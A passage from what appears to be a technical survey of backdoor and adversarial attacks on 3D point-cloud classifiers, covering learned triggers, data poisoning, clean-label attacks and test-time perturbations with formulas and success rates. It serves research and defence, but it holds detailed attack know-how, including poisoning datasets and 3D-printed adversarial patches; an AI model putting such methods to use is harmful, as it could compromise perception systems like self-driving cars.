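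The Euclidean penalty has so much influence because it is nearly the same as a penalty on the size of the trigger $\tau$. Multiplying by $U_j$ preserves length, so where patches do not overlap, the squared movements in each patch add up to the squared size of $\tau$, whatever the shape.

The other two weights made little difference. Raising $\mu_2$ from 1 to 5 reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.15 to 0.11, and varying $\mu_3$ between 0.1 and 2 left it at 0.11 or 0.12. But $\mu_3$ controls the Hausdorff penalty on stray points, which barely affect the Chamfer distance. Without Hausdorff distances for these runs, it is hard to tell whether the penalty limits stray points.

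Because the trigger and the victim train together, each victim gets a different trigger, and the visible change varies widely. The Chamfer distance on ModelNet40 was 0.11 for PointNet++, 0.69 for DGCNN, 0.92 for PointNeXt and 2.60 for PointNet. PointNet's distance is partly due to a weaker penalty, because Feng and colleagues set $\mu_1$ to 0.1 for that network to keep training stable. With the same weight, the distance for PointNet++ was still only 0.72. PointNet captures little local geometry, which would explain why it responds only to larger movements. IBAPC shows a similar pattern, with 3.04 for PointNet and 0.68 for PointNet++.

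None of these experiments replaces the learned trigger with a random one of the same size. Every variant in the ablations is optimised, so the ablations show which version of SPBA works best but not how much the learning contributes. The sign problem makes the missing comparison more relevant, because if the victim responds to a certain kind of roughness, a random spectral trigger with a suitable mix of frequencies might work nearly as well.

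Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to reproduce SPBA's trigger on a physical object, and that ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart lack the sensor noise and uneven density of real scans. Noise and uneven density could affect a spectral trigger in particular, because adding or moving points changes the graph and therefore the eigenvectors.

### 3TPS: a trainable deformation

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Deep Point Cloud Recognization Networks* (Feng, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3TPS, which uses no graph and instead builds its trigger by smoothly deforming the shape with a thin-plate spline. Yang and colleagues classify it as a trainable non-rigid deformation, which can bend a shape as well as turn or move it.

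A thin-plate spline takes its name from the way a thin metal sheet bends when someone pushes it at a few places. The user chooses a set of control points $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and decides where each should go. The spline then moves every other point in space as smoothly as possible. In three dimensions it has the form

$$T(x)=Bx+b+\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j\,\|x-c_j\|$$

where $B$ is a 3×3 matrix and $b$ and the $v_j$ are vectors. The conditions $\sum_j v_j=0$ and $\sum_j v_jc_j^\top=0$ keep the bending under control far from the control points. Together with the chosen destinations, they give a system of $K+4$ linear equations for each coordinate, which has one solution unless all the control points lie in a plane. If the user moves one control point on a chair seat down by 0.05 and holds the others still, the seat dips by 0.05 at that point, and the surface around it follows gradually.

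The destinations of the control points are natural parameters to train. If the control points themselves are fixed, the coefficients $B$, $b$ and $v_j$ depend linearly on the destinations, so the victim's gradient is easy to backpropagate through the spline. Sixteen control points would have 48 learnable numbers, half as many as SPBA's trigger and far fewer than LIRA's generator. An attacker could alternate between updating the destinations and updating the victim, either at every step as in SPBA or with a frozen copy as in LIRA.

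The spline moves each point according to its position, so the order of the points does not matter. Neighbouring points move by similar amounts, so stray points are unlikely as long as the bending is gentle. A spectral trigger needs penalties to avoid them. The spline also gives the same deformed surface whichever points a scanner samples, whereas a spectral trigger changes with the sample.

Splines come with their own measure of visibility, the bending energy:

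$$E(T)=\int\sum_{a,b}\left\|\frac{\partial^2T}{\partial x_a\,\partial x_b}\right\|^2dx$$

Among all functions that send the control points to the chosen destinations, the thin-plate spline has the lowest bending energy. This makes the deformation smooth but not necessarily small. Rotations, stretches and shears have zero second derivatives, so their bending energy is zero however large they are. PointBA-O's rotation and NRBdoor's matrix are therefore thin-plate splines with every $v_j=0$. An optimiser that penalised only bending could produce a plain rotation, which random rotations during training can mask. To limit visibility as LIRA does, the attacker would also have to restrict how far the points move.

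The closest fixed trigger to 3TPS is IRBA, another smooth deformation. Testing both on the same victim models, with the same average movement per point, would show how much an attacker gains by learning the deformation instead of designing it.

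## Triggers optimised without control of the victim's training

IBAPC, SPBA and 3TPS require the attacker to train the victim model. A data-poisoning attacker has to finish the trigger before the victim is trained, usually without knowing which network the user will choose. Four attacks on point clouds work under these conditions, and they differ in how much of the trigger they learn. PCBA learns a position in space, and SRBA learns a shift defined by one to three numbers. MorphNet and iBA each train a network that redraws the whole shape.

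### PCBA: learning where to put a cluster

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) introduced PCBA, which adds a small cluster of points near an object, much as PointBA-I does, but uses an optimiser to choose the location. Like AdvDoor, it is a one-to-one attack. In the paper's example, a self-driving car classifies a pedestrian carrying a ball as a car.

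The triggered shape is $X\cup V$, where the cluster $V=\{u_i+c\}$ has a local form given by the points $u_i$ and a location $c$. To find $c$, the attacker trains a surrogate classifier on a small dataset of their own. Let $p(t\mid X)$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to the target class, $D_s$ the attacker's shapes from the source class, and $d(c,X)$ the distance from $c$ to the nearest point of $X$. The attacker solves

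$$\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}d(c,X)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}p\big(t\mid X\cup\{c\}\big)\ \ge\ \epsilon_0+\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the average target probability before the attacker adds anything, usually close to zero, and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. The attacker therefore looks for the closest location at which one extra point raises the target probability by two percentage points on average. The cluster has to stay close to the object because a scanner's software cuts each object out of the scene with a box, and a distant cluster would fall outside it.

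Two percentage points is a tiny effect compared with that of AdvDoor's perturbation, which is meant to change the surrogate's prediction. Xiang and colleagues explain that a small common perturbation can redirect a whole class of images, but that in point clouds even a moderately large $\epsilon$ may leave only locations far from the object. PCBA uses the surrogate to find a helpful direction and relies on the poisoning for the rest of the effect.

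The attacker solves the problem by gradient descent on

$$J(c,\lambda)=\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}\Big[\lambda\,d(c,X)-\log p\big(t\mid X\cup\{c\}\big)\Big]$$

After each step, the attacker checks the constraint. If it holds, they multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5, which pulls the location towards the object. If it fails, they divide $\lambda$ by 1.5, which gives the classification term more weight. They run 3,000 steps from each of ten random starting points and keep the closest location that satisfied the constraint.

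A second, simpler optimisation sets the size of the cluster so that its spacing resembles that of the rest of the cloud, since outlier filters flag points whose spacing differs. For each cluster shape, the attacker measures the median distance from a point to its four nearest neighbours, then searches a grid of sizes for the closest match. Xiang and colleagues did this for points on a sphere, inside a ball and on half a sphere, and compared them with an evenly spaced sphere of fixed radius. With no filter in place, the choice of cluster made little difference, and average success on ModelNet40 was between 93.2% and 96.9% for every combination of cluster and victim network.

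The surrogate was a PointNet trained on 1,000 ModelNet40 shapes. The victims trained on 8,843 other shapes plus 15 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 0.17%. Xiang and colleagues also used KITTI, a dataset of laser-scanned street scenes, and reduced its classes to "vehicle" and "human". They ran 36 attacks, covering nine pairs of classes and four forms of cluster, against PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. Every attack succeeded at least 87% of the time and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. In three attacks they examined more closely, eight poisoned shapes were enough for a success rate above 80%.

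Some of these percentages are based on few shapes, because each attack uses test shapes from only one class. The rates for cones are all multiples of five, which suggests there were only 20 test cones.

To test the location search, Xiang and colleagues placed the cluster at 50 random locations in the attack from "chair" to "toilet", keeping the average distance from the chairs the same. The attack succeeded 94.0% of the time with the optimised location and 91.0% with the best random one, but some random locations did badly. The search therefore helps the attacker mainly by avoiding bad locations. This is useful when the attacker cannot test the trigger on the victim, although they could also try random locations on a poisoned surrogate. It probably matters most when few shapes are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PointNCBW*, measured success rates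 above 98% for both PCBA and a fixed sphere.

The attack also works under a weak constraint. With $\epsilon=0.005$, the cluster sat very close to the chair and the attack still succeeded 89% of the time. Larger values generally raised the success rate but moved the cluster further from the chair.

### SRBA: leaving the coordinates alone

Some point clouds store extra features alongside each point's three coordinates. KITTI's laser scanner recorded reflection intensity, the strength of the light returning from each point. ModelNet10 and ModelNet40 can supply surface normals, because their shapes come from computer models with known surfaces. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts its trigger in these extra features. Yang and colleagues cite a journal version from 2026.

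Write each point as $(p,f)$, where $p$ is its position and $f$ its extra features. The attacker selects $w$ points by farthest point sampling and changes each of them to

$$\big(p,\ \mathcal{G}(f+s)\big)$$

The shift $s$ is the same for every selected point in every shape, so the trigger is universal. The shift is one number for intensity and three for normals. The function $\mathcal{G}$ brings the result back into the valid range, for instance by clipping an intensity or rescaling a normal to length 1. If the normal on a tabletop is $(0,0,1)$ and the shift is $(0.3,0,0)$, the new normal is about $(0.287,0,0.958)$, which is tilted by 17 degrees although the tabletop is still flat.

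SRBA moves no points, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances between the clean and triggered coordinates are zero. However, it works only on networks that take the extra features as input. A user who trains on coordinates alone, as in many ModelNet40 experiments, unknowingly discards the trigger.

Ning and colleagues choose the shift by minimising

$$O(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(g'(X_i^s),\,t\big)+\lambda\|s\|_1$$

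where $X_i^s$ is a shape with shift $s$, $g'$ is a surrogate trained for a few epochs on poisoned data, and $\|s\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $s$. Changing $s$ changes the poisoned data and therefore the surrogate's weights, so each new candidate calls for another short training run. Bayesian optimisation suits this kind of problem because it needs no gradients and few trials:

1. Score several random shifts.
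2. Fit a probability model, such as a Gaussian process, to the scores. For any untried shift, the model gives a predicted score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$.
3. Use an acquisition function to choose the shift that is most worth trying next.
4. Score that shift, refit the model and repeat. At the end, keep the shift with the lowest score.

A common acquisition function is the expected improvement on the lowest score so far, $O^*$:

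$$EI=(O^*-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{O^*-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. If the lowest score so far is 1.0, a shift with a predicted score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.10. A shift with a worse predicted score of 1.1 but an uncertainty of 0.5 has an expected improvement of about 0.15. The algorithm therefore tries the second shift first, which leads it to explore regions where its predictions are uncertain.

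At a poisoning rate of 5%, SRBA succeeded at least 94.4% of the time on six victim networks and three datasets. It did worse in the all-to-all setting, where the success rate ranged from 38.8% for DGCNN on ModelNet40 to 90.8% for a transformer network on ModelNet10.

The ablations suggest that the search may be unnecessary. Ning and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 random shifts, found that most of them worked, and concluded that an attacker could choose one by hand. It also made little difference whether the attacker selected the points at random or by farthest point sampling. Shifting only 100 points per shape still gave a success rate of around 80%, and a trigger about a quarter as large by Wasserstein distance succeeded between 92.1% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the dataset. SRBA works mainly because of where the trigger is, and in practice it behaves much like a fixed trigger.

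### Why correct labels make poisoning harder

PCBA and SRBA both change the labels of poisoned samples, so anyone who inspects a chair labelled "toilet" can see that the label is wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this, but the network is less likely to learn the trigger, as with PointCBA.

Under the usual classification loss, if a network gives the labelled class a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is $p-1$. A chair labelled "toilet" might have $p=0.01$ and a gradient of −0.99, while a real toilet might already have $p=0.99$ because of its shape, and so a gradient of −0.01. The mislabelled chair pushes the score about a hundred times as hard, and the trigger is the only feature that can explain its label.

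Li and colleagues compared attacks with changed and correct labels, using a cube, a cylinder and a single point as triggers. The success rate on three datasets was between 96.7% and 99.7% with changed labels, and between 43.8% and 64.3% with correct labels and their feature-disentangling rotations.

Clean-label attackers are also limited by the supply of suitable samples. If a dataset has $K$ classes of equal size, they can poison at most $1/K$ of it, or 2.5% for 40 classes. Wei and colleagues attribute PointCBA's poor results on datasets with many classes to this limit. Against PointNet, its success rate was 64.8% on ShapeNetPart, which has 16 classes, and 31.3% on ModelNet40. However, they poisoned only 1% of each dataset, which is below the limit in both cases, so other differences between the datasets must have contributed.

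Wei and colleagues' own method gets round the limit by using a trigger that steers predictions away from the target class instead of towards it. They take shapes from outside the target class, move their features close to that class, add a small sphere and keep the correct labels. The network learns to associate the sphere with shapes outside the target class. With the sphere added, PointNet misclassified 82.1% of target-class shapes on ModelNet40. This is enough for the method's purpose, which is to let dataset owners prove that somebody trained on their data, but it would not let an attacker make the network assign other objects to a chosen class.

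### MorphNet: a generator trained on a clean surrogate

Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, kept the ordinary direction and trained a network, MorphNet, to deform each shape towards any class the attacker names. It has the form

$$M(x,t)=T_2\big(\big[\,T_1(x),\ P(T_1(x),t)\,\big]\big)$$

$T_1$ turns the points into features. One copy of these features goes straight to $T_2$ and preserves the overall shape. The other goes through $P$, which compresses it to a short code, attaches a marker for the target class and expands the result into new features, starting from points sampled on a sphere. $T_2$ combines both sets of features into a new point cloud. Tian and colleagues use two such modules in a row and feed the original shape into the second one again to preserve its structure.

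The training loss has up to three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\log f^{\text{clean}}_t\big(M(x,t)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{den}$$

The first term is small when a cleanly trained surrogate gives each deformed shape a high probability of class $t$. $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ sums the Chamfer distances between the original shape and the output of each module. $\mathcal{L}_{den}$ takes the 30 most isolated points in a shape and averages their distances to their three nearest neighbours, which discourages stray points. Only an enhanced version, MorphNet*, uses this term.

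SPBA's trigger loss has a similar structure but uses the victim model as its classifier. MorphNet's surrogate is never trained on the trigger, so the first term alone is the objective of a test-time adversarial attack.

To poison the data, MorphNet's attacker takes some shapes from each class and deforms them towards that same class, leaving the labels correct. This strengthens the surrogate's classification of a poisoned chair as a chair, whereas PointCBA's optimised rotations weaken it. At test time, MorphNet's attacker can deform any object towards any chosen class. STONE also lets the attacker choose the target, but it uses a sphere with different settings for different classes instead of a trained generator.

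With 30% of the data poisoned, MorphNet's average success rate was 82.4% over the 40 classes of ModelNet40 and 76.7% over the 55 classes of ShapeNetCore. The poisoned shapes in ModelNet40 are divided among 40 targets, so each target has only about 74 of them, or 0.75% of the dataset. Tian and colleagues also adapted the universal trigger from the 2020 video backdoor, using 20 optimised points in place of the patch. It averaged 18.3% on five classes, compared with MorphNet's 75.5%.

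The weight $\lambda$ balances success against visibility. Tian and colleagues sum the distances over all points instead of averaging them, so the Chamfer values below can be compared only with each other.

| $\lambda$ | Success rate | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.6% | 2.12 |
| 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.28 |
| 0.02 | 82.4% | 3.81 |
| 0.01 | 83.1% | 6.37 |

The main results match a weight of 0.02, although the set-up description gives 0.05 as the default. Using one module instead of two lowered the success rate to 57.4%, and adding a third brought no improvement over two. A plain folding autoencoder of similar complexity reached 81.3%, but with a Chamfer distance of 6.31. MorphNet's structure therefore reduces the visible change much more than it raises the success rate.

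The penalty on stray points lowered the attack's success rate from 82.4% to 62.8%, while the Chamfer distance barely changed, from 3.81 to 3.78. This suggests that a few isolated points account for much of the attack's success, which would be unsurprising in PointNet, where a single point can set the value of a feature.

As with AdvDoor, the main results do not include the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model. MorphNet is trained to fool a clean PointNet, and the main victim is also a PointNet, so ordinary adversarial effects may account for some of the 82.4% success rate. Success rose with the poisoning rate, so the poisoning also contributes.

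### iBA: using the errors of an autoencoder

iBA, by Bian and colleagues, uses an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of a shape as the triggered version. The attacker trains the autoencoder, replaces a small share of the training shapes with their reconstructions and relabels them as the target class. At test time, the attacker submits a reconstruction instead of the original shape.

The encoder first computes 64 features for each of the 1,024 points. Further layers and a maximum over all points produce 1,024 features that describe the whole shape. The encoder attaches these to each point's features, processes the combination and takes another maximum to produce a code $z$ of 512 numbers.

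The decoder starts with a flat square grid of 32×32 points, the same for every shape, and bends it twice:

$$\hat X=\mathrm{fold}_2\big(\mathrm{fold}_1(X^{grid},z),\,z\big)$$

The first fold is a small network that maps the two coordinates of a grid point, together with $z$, to a position in space. The second maps this position, again with $z$, to the final one. Neighbouring grid points tend to end up close together, like points on a folded sheet of paper. A sheet cannot easily split into four chair legs, so the copies lose fine parts and acquire grid-like textures and distortions. These flaws vary between shapes but share a style that the victim can learn to recognise.

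The training loss combines two distances between a shape and its copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AE}=\lambda_1\,CD(X,\hat X)+\lambda_2\,SWD(X,\hat X),\qquad\lambda_1=1,\ \lambda_2=0.001$$

$SWD$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares sorted projections of the two point sets onto many lines. It is sensitive to differences in point density that the Chamfer distance can miss. For example, if one set has points on a line at 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the other has points at 0, 1, 1 and 1, the Chamfer distance is zero because every point has an exact match in the other set. But when the sorted points are compared in order, the second and third pairs each differ by 1, so the average difference is 0.5.

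Neither distance involves a classifier or a class label, so iBA's trigger is learned but not adversarial. The trigger comes from errors in the autoencoder's copies. Training reduces these errors, and a perfect autoencoder would leave no trigger.

### Adjusting iBA's strength

An attacker who wants a fainter trigger cannot simply average the original and the copy point by point, because the decoder's points come from a grid and do not correspond to particular points of the original. Bian and colleagues instead treat each shape as a function on a sphere, which records how far the surface lies from the unit sphere in each direction. They write this function as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are patterns on a sphere that range from smooth to jagged, like the eigenvectors of a graph. If $c_X$ and $c_{G(X)}$ are the coefficients of the original and the copy, the blend is

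$$c_t=(1-t)\,c_X+t\,c_{G(X)}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 for the original to 1 for the full trigger. The blended coefficients describe a continuous surface, and the attacker still has to decide where on it to put the points. They take a share $1-t$ of the directions from the original and a share $t$ from the copy. Bian and colleagues use patterns up to order 100, or $101^2=10{,}201$ coefficients, at which point the error from leaving out finer patterns is negligible.

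On PointNet++ and DGCNN, $t=0.4$ was already enough for an effective attack. At $t\le0.2$, the triggered shapes no longer formed a separate group in DGCNN's features, yet the attack still had considerable success.

### Which reconstruction errors work

On ModelNet40, at full strength and a poisoning rate of 2%, iBA succeeded 82.0% of the time on PointNet and at least 98.8% of the time on PointNet++, DGCNN and two other networks. Changing the target class made almost no difference. Ning and colleagues, who use the attack's earlier name, MirrorAttack, also found it weakest on PointNet. It succeeded only 64.8% of the time there, even with 5% of the data poisoned, but at least 95.6% of the time on five other networks.

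Bian and colleagues' ablations on ModelNet10 help to explain it. The table gives success rates, with Chamfer distances multiplied by 100.

| Autoencoder | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, both losses | 81.3% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.20 |
| Folding, Chamfer only | 72.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 0.21 |
| Folding, Wasserstein only | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Diffusion | 4.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% | 0.10 |

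Adding the Wasserstein term to the Chamfer loss raised success on PointNet by nearly nine percentage points without making the change larger. Using the Wasserstein term alone raised it by another 17 points, but made the copies 60% less accurate by Chamfer distance.

The diffusion autoencoder, which rebuilds a shape by gradually removing noise, made copies twice as accurate, but they failed almost completely as triggers on PointNet. Bian and colleagues split the errors by frequency and found that the folding autoencoder mainly disturbs the middle frequencies, whereas the diffusion autoencoder and weaker settings of $t$ shift the changes towards high frequencies. PointNet captures local geometry poorly, which makes such a trigger hard for it to learn and may also explain SPBA's larger distances on it. Bian and colleagues caution that geometry, strength and network structure vary together in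 these tests, and that nobody has yet separated their effects.

iBA's generator is not tied to a classifier, so an attacker can also use it against other kinds of model. Yang and colleagues used the copies it produces to backdoor autoencoders, which then output a shape chosen by the attacker for triggered inputs. On ModelNet10, the Chamfer distance between these outputs and the chosen shape was 0.0022 with ordinary poisoning. Adding a loss term that removed traces of the original object from the autoencoder's latent code reduced it to 0.0019. This term requires control of training, but the trigger was the same in both cases.

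### From surrogate to victim

A trigger optimised on a surrogate network has to work on the victim's network too. Test-time attacks on point clouds transfer poorly between networks. Xiang and colleagues added 32 points to each test shape, optimised their locations to fool the surrogate, and tested the resulting shapes on victim networks trained on clean data. They suggest that max pooling may select different points in the two networks, so a point that decides one network's answer may not influence the other's.

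The next table lists these results with those of the backdoor attacks on ModelNet40. Every attack used a PointNet surrogate except iBA, which has no surrogate. The tasks and poisoning rates differ, so the table is mainly useful for comparing victims within each attack.

| Attack | PointNet victim | PointNet++ victim | DGCNN victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attack, average of seven class pairs | – | 11.6% | 22.7% |
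| PCBA, points inside a ball | 94.9% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| MorphNet | 82.4% | 49.9% | 42.4% |
| MorphNet* | 62.8% | 39.1% | 32.5% |
| iBA | 82.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

PCBA works equally well when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. It uses the surrogate only to choose a location for the cluster, and any victim can then learn to associate the cluster with the target class from the changed labels. MorphNet loses about 40% to 50% of its success. Part of its trigger is probably specific to PointNet, and training with correct labels does little to make a different network learn the rest. These causes could be separated by running MorphNet with changed labels, or by training it on a DGCNN surrogate and attacking DGCNN. The second test would also check whether DGCNN is harder to backdoor this way regardless of the surrogate.

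An attacker can also look for changes that affect many networks similarly. Wei and colleagues first rotate each shape to bring its features closer to the target class on a PointNet surrogate, then move individual points. They argue that most point-cloud networks rely on maximum pooling and therefore misclassify rotated shapes in similar ways. When moving points, they combine the gradients of successive steps, which keeps the changes from overfitting the surrogate. In their tests, the attack transferred best when all past gradients had equal weight.

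The main drawback of giving up joint training is that the attacker must use the same trigger against every victim model. SPBA can learn a faint trigger for PointNet++ and a much stronger one for PointNet, but an attacker using iBA must choose a single strength before releasing the data. At $t=1$, the change is larger than needed for PointNet++ and DGCNN, but the attack still fails on PointNet nearly a fifth of the time.

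An attacker who only poisons the training data needs far less access than one who controls training, and does not have to persuade anyone to accept a finished model. PCBA's attacker had 1,000 labelled shapes and contributed 15 more, and iBA's generator can learn from shapes without labels. One poisoned dataset can also backdoor every model trained on it.

An attacker may be able to recover some of the benefits of joint training by running it on surrogates. SRBA does this in a limited way, since it scores each shift on a surrogate that has begun to learn the backdoor. An attacker could also train a generator together with several poisoned surrogates of different architectures, then freeze the generator and release only the data. None of the four attacks does this, although Bian and colleagues name LIRA and AdvDoor as examples to follow for stronger learned triggers in 3D.

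## Adversarial attacks on clean 3D models, and a method that serves both purposes

An attacker who cannot alter the training data or the model can still alter the input. In a test-time adversarial attack, the attacker searches for a change to a shape that makes a normally trained network misclassify it. AdvDoor and MorphNet turn such changes into backdoor triggers, and a 2026 method, UAtt3D, can produce either a test-time attack or a trigger.

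### How a test-time attack finds its change

Take a shape $X$ with correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ whose weights $\theta$ the attacker cannot change. Most attacks that move points solve some version of this problem:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ L_{mis}\big(f_\theta(X+\Delta),\,y\big)+\beta\,D(X,\,X+\Delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

$\Delta$ is a table with one shift per point. $L_{mis}$ falls as the network becomes less likely to give the correct label, so it can be the ordinary classification loss with its sign reversed. A targeted attack instead uses the loss for one chosen wrong label. $D$ is a distance such as the Chamfer distance, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Some attacks also limit each coordinate's movement to $\varepsilon$.

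The attacker computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the coordinates and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the sum. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but changes the weights instead of the shapes. Many attacks repeat the search with different values of $\beta$, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure, to find roughly the smallest change that still works. PCBA's optimiser adjusts $\lambda$ in the same way.

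Adding points requires little modification, because the attacker can optimise the new points' coordinates. Deleting points leaves no coordinates to adjust, so the attacker scores each point by its contribution to the classification and removes the most important ones.

The gradient is available only in a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the victim model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker either computes the change on a surrogate model and hopes it transfers, or queries the victim model and uses its outputs to find the change. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2025) studies the most restricted query attack on 3D scenes, where the attacker sees only the predicted label.

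### Early attacks and geometric restrictions

Researchers adapted the first point-cloud attacks from work on images. IFGM, for example, repeatedly shifts points along the gradient. Without further restrictions, this tends to pull points off the surface, where they are easy to see and filter out. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes several later attacks that use geometry to prevent this. The KNN attack penalises points that lie far from their neighbours, and GeoA3 takes local curvature into account.

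SI-Adv lets each point move only within the plane that touches the surface there. If $n_i$ is the surface normal at a point, the restriction removes the part of the shift that points out of the surface:

$$\Delta_i\ \leftarrow\ \Delta_i-\langle\Delta_i,n_i\rangle\,n_i$$

On a flat tabletop, the points slide sideways and the top stays flat.

HiT-ADV, from *Hide in Thicket* (2024), bends the shape smoothly. It searches for regions where the network is vulnerable and people are unlikely to notice a change, then deforms those regions with Gaussian kernels.

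*On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer models combining 3D shapes with language are also vulnerable to test-time attacks when the attacker will accept any wrong output. These models were harder to steer towards a specific harmful output than comparable image models were.

### SCP: moving a few points

Most of these attacks move nearly every point. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, introduced SCP, a white-box attack that moves between 32 and 62 points out of 1,024. It works in three steps:

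1. Compute the gradient of $L_{mis}$ for each point and keep the 256 points with the largest gradients.
2. Build a subset one point at a time, keeping a candidate only if the loss still curves upwards in every direction when the points move together.
3. Solve the general problem with only the subset free to move.

The second step uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Let $A$ be the Hessian for the points already in the subset, $C$ the one for the candidate, and $B$ the mixed derivatives between them. The candidate passes if the smallest eigenvalue of

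$$C-B^\top A^{-1}B$$

is positive, or negative by less than one millionth.

SCP succeeded on every test shape for four networks and two datasets. On ModelNet40, it moved an average of 34 points for PointNet and 62 for DGCNN. MiniPert, the best earlier attack that moves only a few points, succeeded 89.4% of the time on PointNet by moving 36 points. On a transformer network, MiniPert succeeded only 54.7% of the time and moved 207 points, whereas SCP moved 52.

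Moving just two points fooled PointNet 87.8% of the time, which is plausible because one point can set the value of a feature in PointNet. But the two points had to move a long way. The square root of their summed squared movements averaged 0.449, so the larger movement must have averaged at least $0.449/\sqrt2\approx0.32$. With 34 points, the typical movement was about 0.09. SI-Adv moved 998 points by about 0.025 each. SCP's Chamfer distance is about a quarter of SI-Adv's, but the 990 points that SCP left in place lower this average.

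Tang and colleagues attribute SCP's strength to cooperation, meaning that the selected points have more effect together than separately. Their test does not quite measure this. The interaction term $B^\top A^{-1}B$ can only lower the eigenvalues, so interaction between points makes a candidate less likely to pass. A candidate that does not interact with the others passes whenever its own loss curves upwards. The ablations found almost no difference between step-by-step selection and selection based on the full Hessian, except that the step-by-step method took at least 85% less computing time. They did not include a comparison with taking the 34 points with the largest gradients, which would show whether the Hessian test is necessary.

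SCP can also work on physical objects. Tang and colleagues restricted the subset to neighbouring points, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to a printed object and scanned the result. PointNet misclassified the patched objects they show. *Hide in Thicket* lists several reasons why digital attacks weaken after printing and scanning, including stray points and movements that rearrange the points without altering the shape. Scanning samples the surface again, so it can preserve a bump but not a particular arrangement of points.

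### CoSA: changes that transfer

Ji and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well between point-cloud networks than between image networks. An attack from *Topo-ADV* (2026), which alters a shape's topology, succeeded 22.9% of the time when computed on PointNet and tested on DGCNN, and 21.2% of the time in the opposite direction. The oldest attack in the comparison succeeded 6.8% and 9.2% of the time, respectively.

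Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace*, argue that optimising every point separately exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. Their attack, CoSA, changes a compressed description of the shape instead. A pretrained autoencoder turns the shape into a code $z$ of 384 numbers. For each class, a clustering algorithm summarises the codes of known shapes as five prototypes, which form the columns of a matrix $D_y$. The attacker finds weights $\alpha$ that approximately rebuild $z$ from a few prototypes, shifts the prototypes, and decodes the result:

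$$X^{adv}=\mathrm{Dec}\big((D_y+U\Gamma)\,\alpha\big)$$

$U$ contains three directions in the space of codes, and $\Gamma$ sets how far each prototype moves along them. The attacker optimises both on the surrogate for 2,000 steps, then limits each coordinate's movement to $\varepsilon$.

With PointNet as the surrogate and $\varepsilon=0.18$, CoSA succeeded 55.1% of the time on DGCNN, 48.8% on the transformer network PCT and 62.7% on PointMamba, which uses a newer state-space design. The best earlier attack reached 39.3% on DGCNN and 50.8% on PointMamba. PointNet was a harder target, with success rates of 39.7% when DGCNN was the surrogate and 35.5% when PCT was. This $\varepsilon$ is a fairly loose limit, since it lets a coordinate move by 9% of the width of a shape 2 units wide.

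The prototypes account for most of the improvement. With neither the prototypes nor the restriction to three directions, the success rate on DGCNN was 27.4%. The restriction alone raised it to 32.2%, the prototypes alone to 52.3%, and both together to 55.1%. However, five prototypes cannot reproduce every detail of a particular chair, so the decoded shape already differs from the original before the attacker shifts anything. A network might misclassify some of these unshifted shapes, but the ablation does not include them.

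### NoPain: an attack without a classifier

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NoPain*, do without a surrogate classifier. Their attack uses only a dataset of shapes and a pretrained autoencoder, which turns each shape into a feature vector $y_i$. An algorithm then divides a space of random noise among the $N$ shapes. A noise vector $x$ belongs to the shape with the largest value of

$$\langle y_i,x\rangle+h_i$$

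and the algorithm adjusts the numbers $h_i$ until each shape has an equal share of the noise. The result is an optimal transport map, which matches noise to shapes at the lowest total cost. The map jumps where the region of one shape meets that of another. If the two shapes' features are very different, Li and colleagues treat the border as singular and mix the features:

$$\hat y=\lambda_i y_i+\lambda_k y_k,\qquad\lambda_i+\lambda_k=1$$

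Decoding $\hat y$ gives the adversarial shape. This needs no repeated optimisation for each shape, so it takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with 6 to 52 seconds for the other attacks tested.

On ModelNet40, NoPain with a diffusion autoencoder succeeded 100% of the time against PointNet, 88.7% against DGCNN, 85.7% against PCT and 82.8% against PointConv, a convolutional network. On ShapeNetPart, its success rates against the same four networks were between 53.3% and 75.0%.

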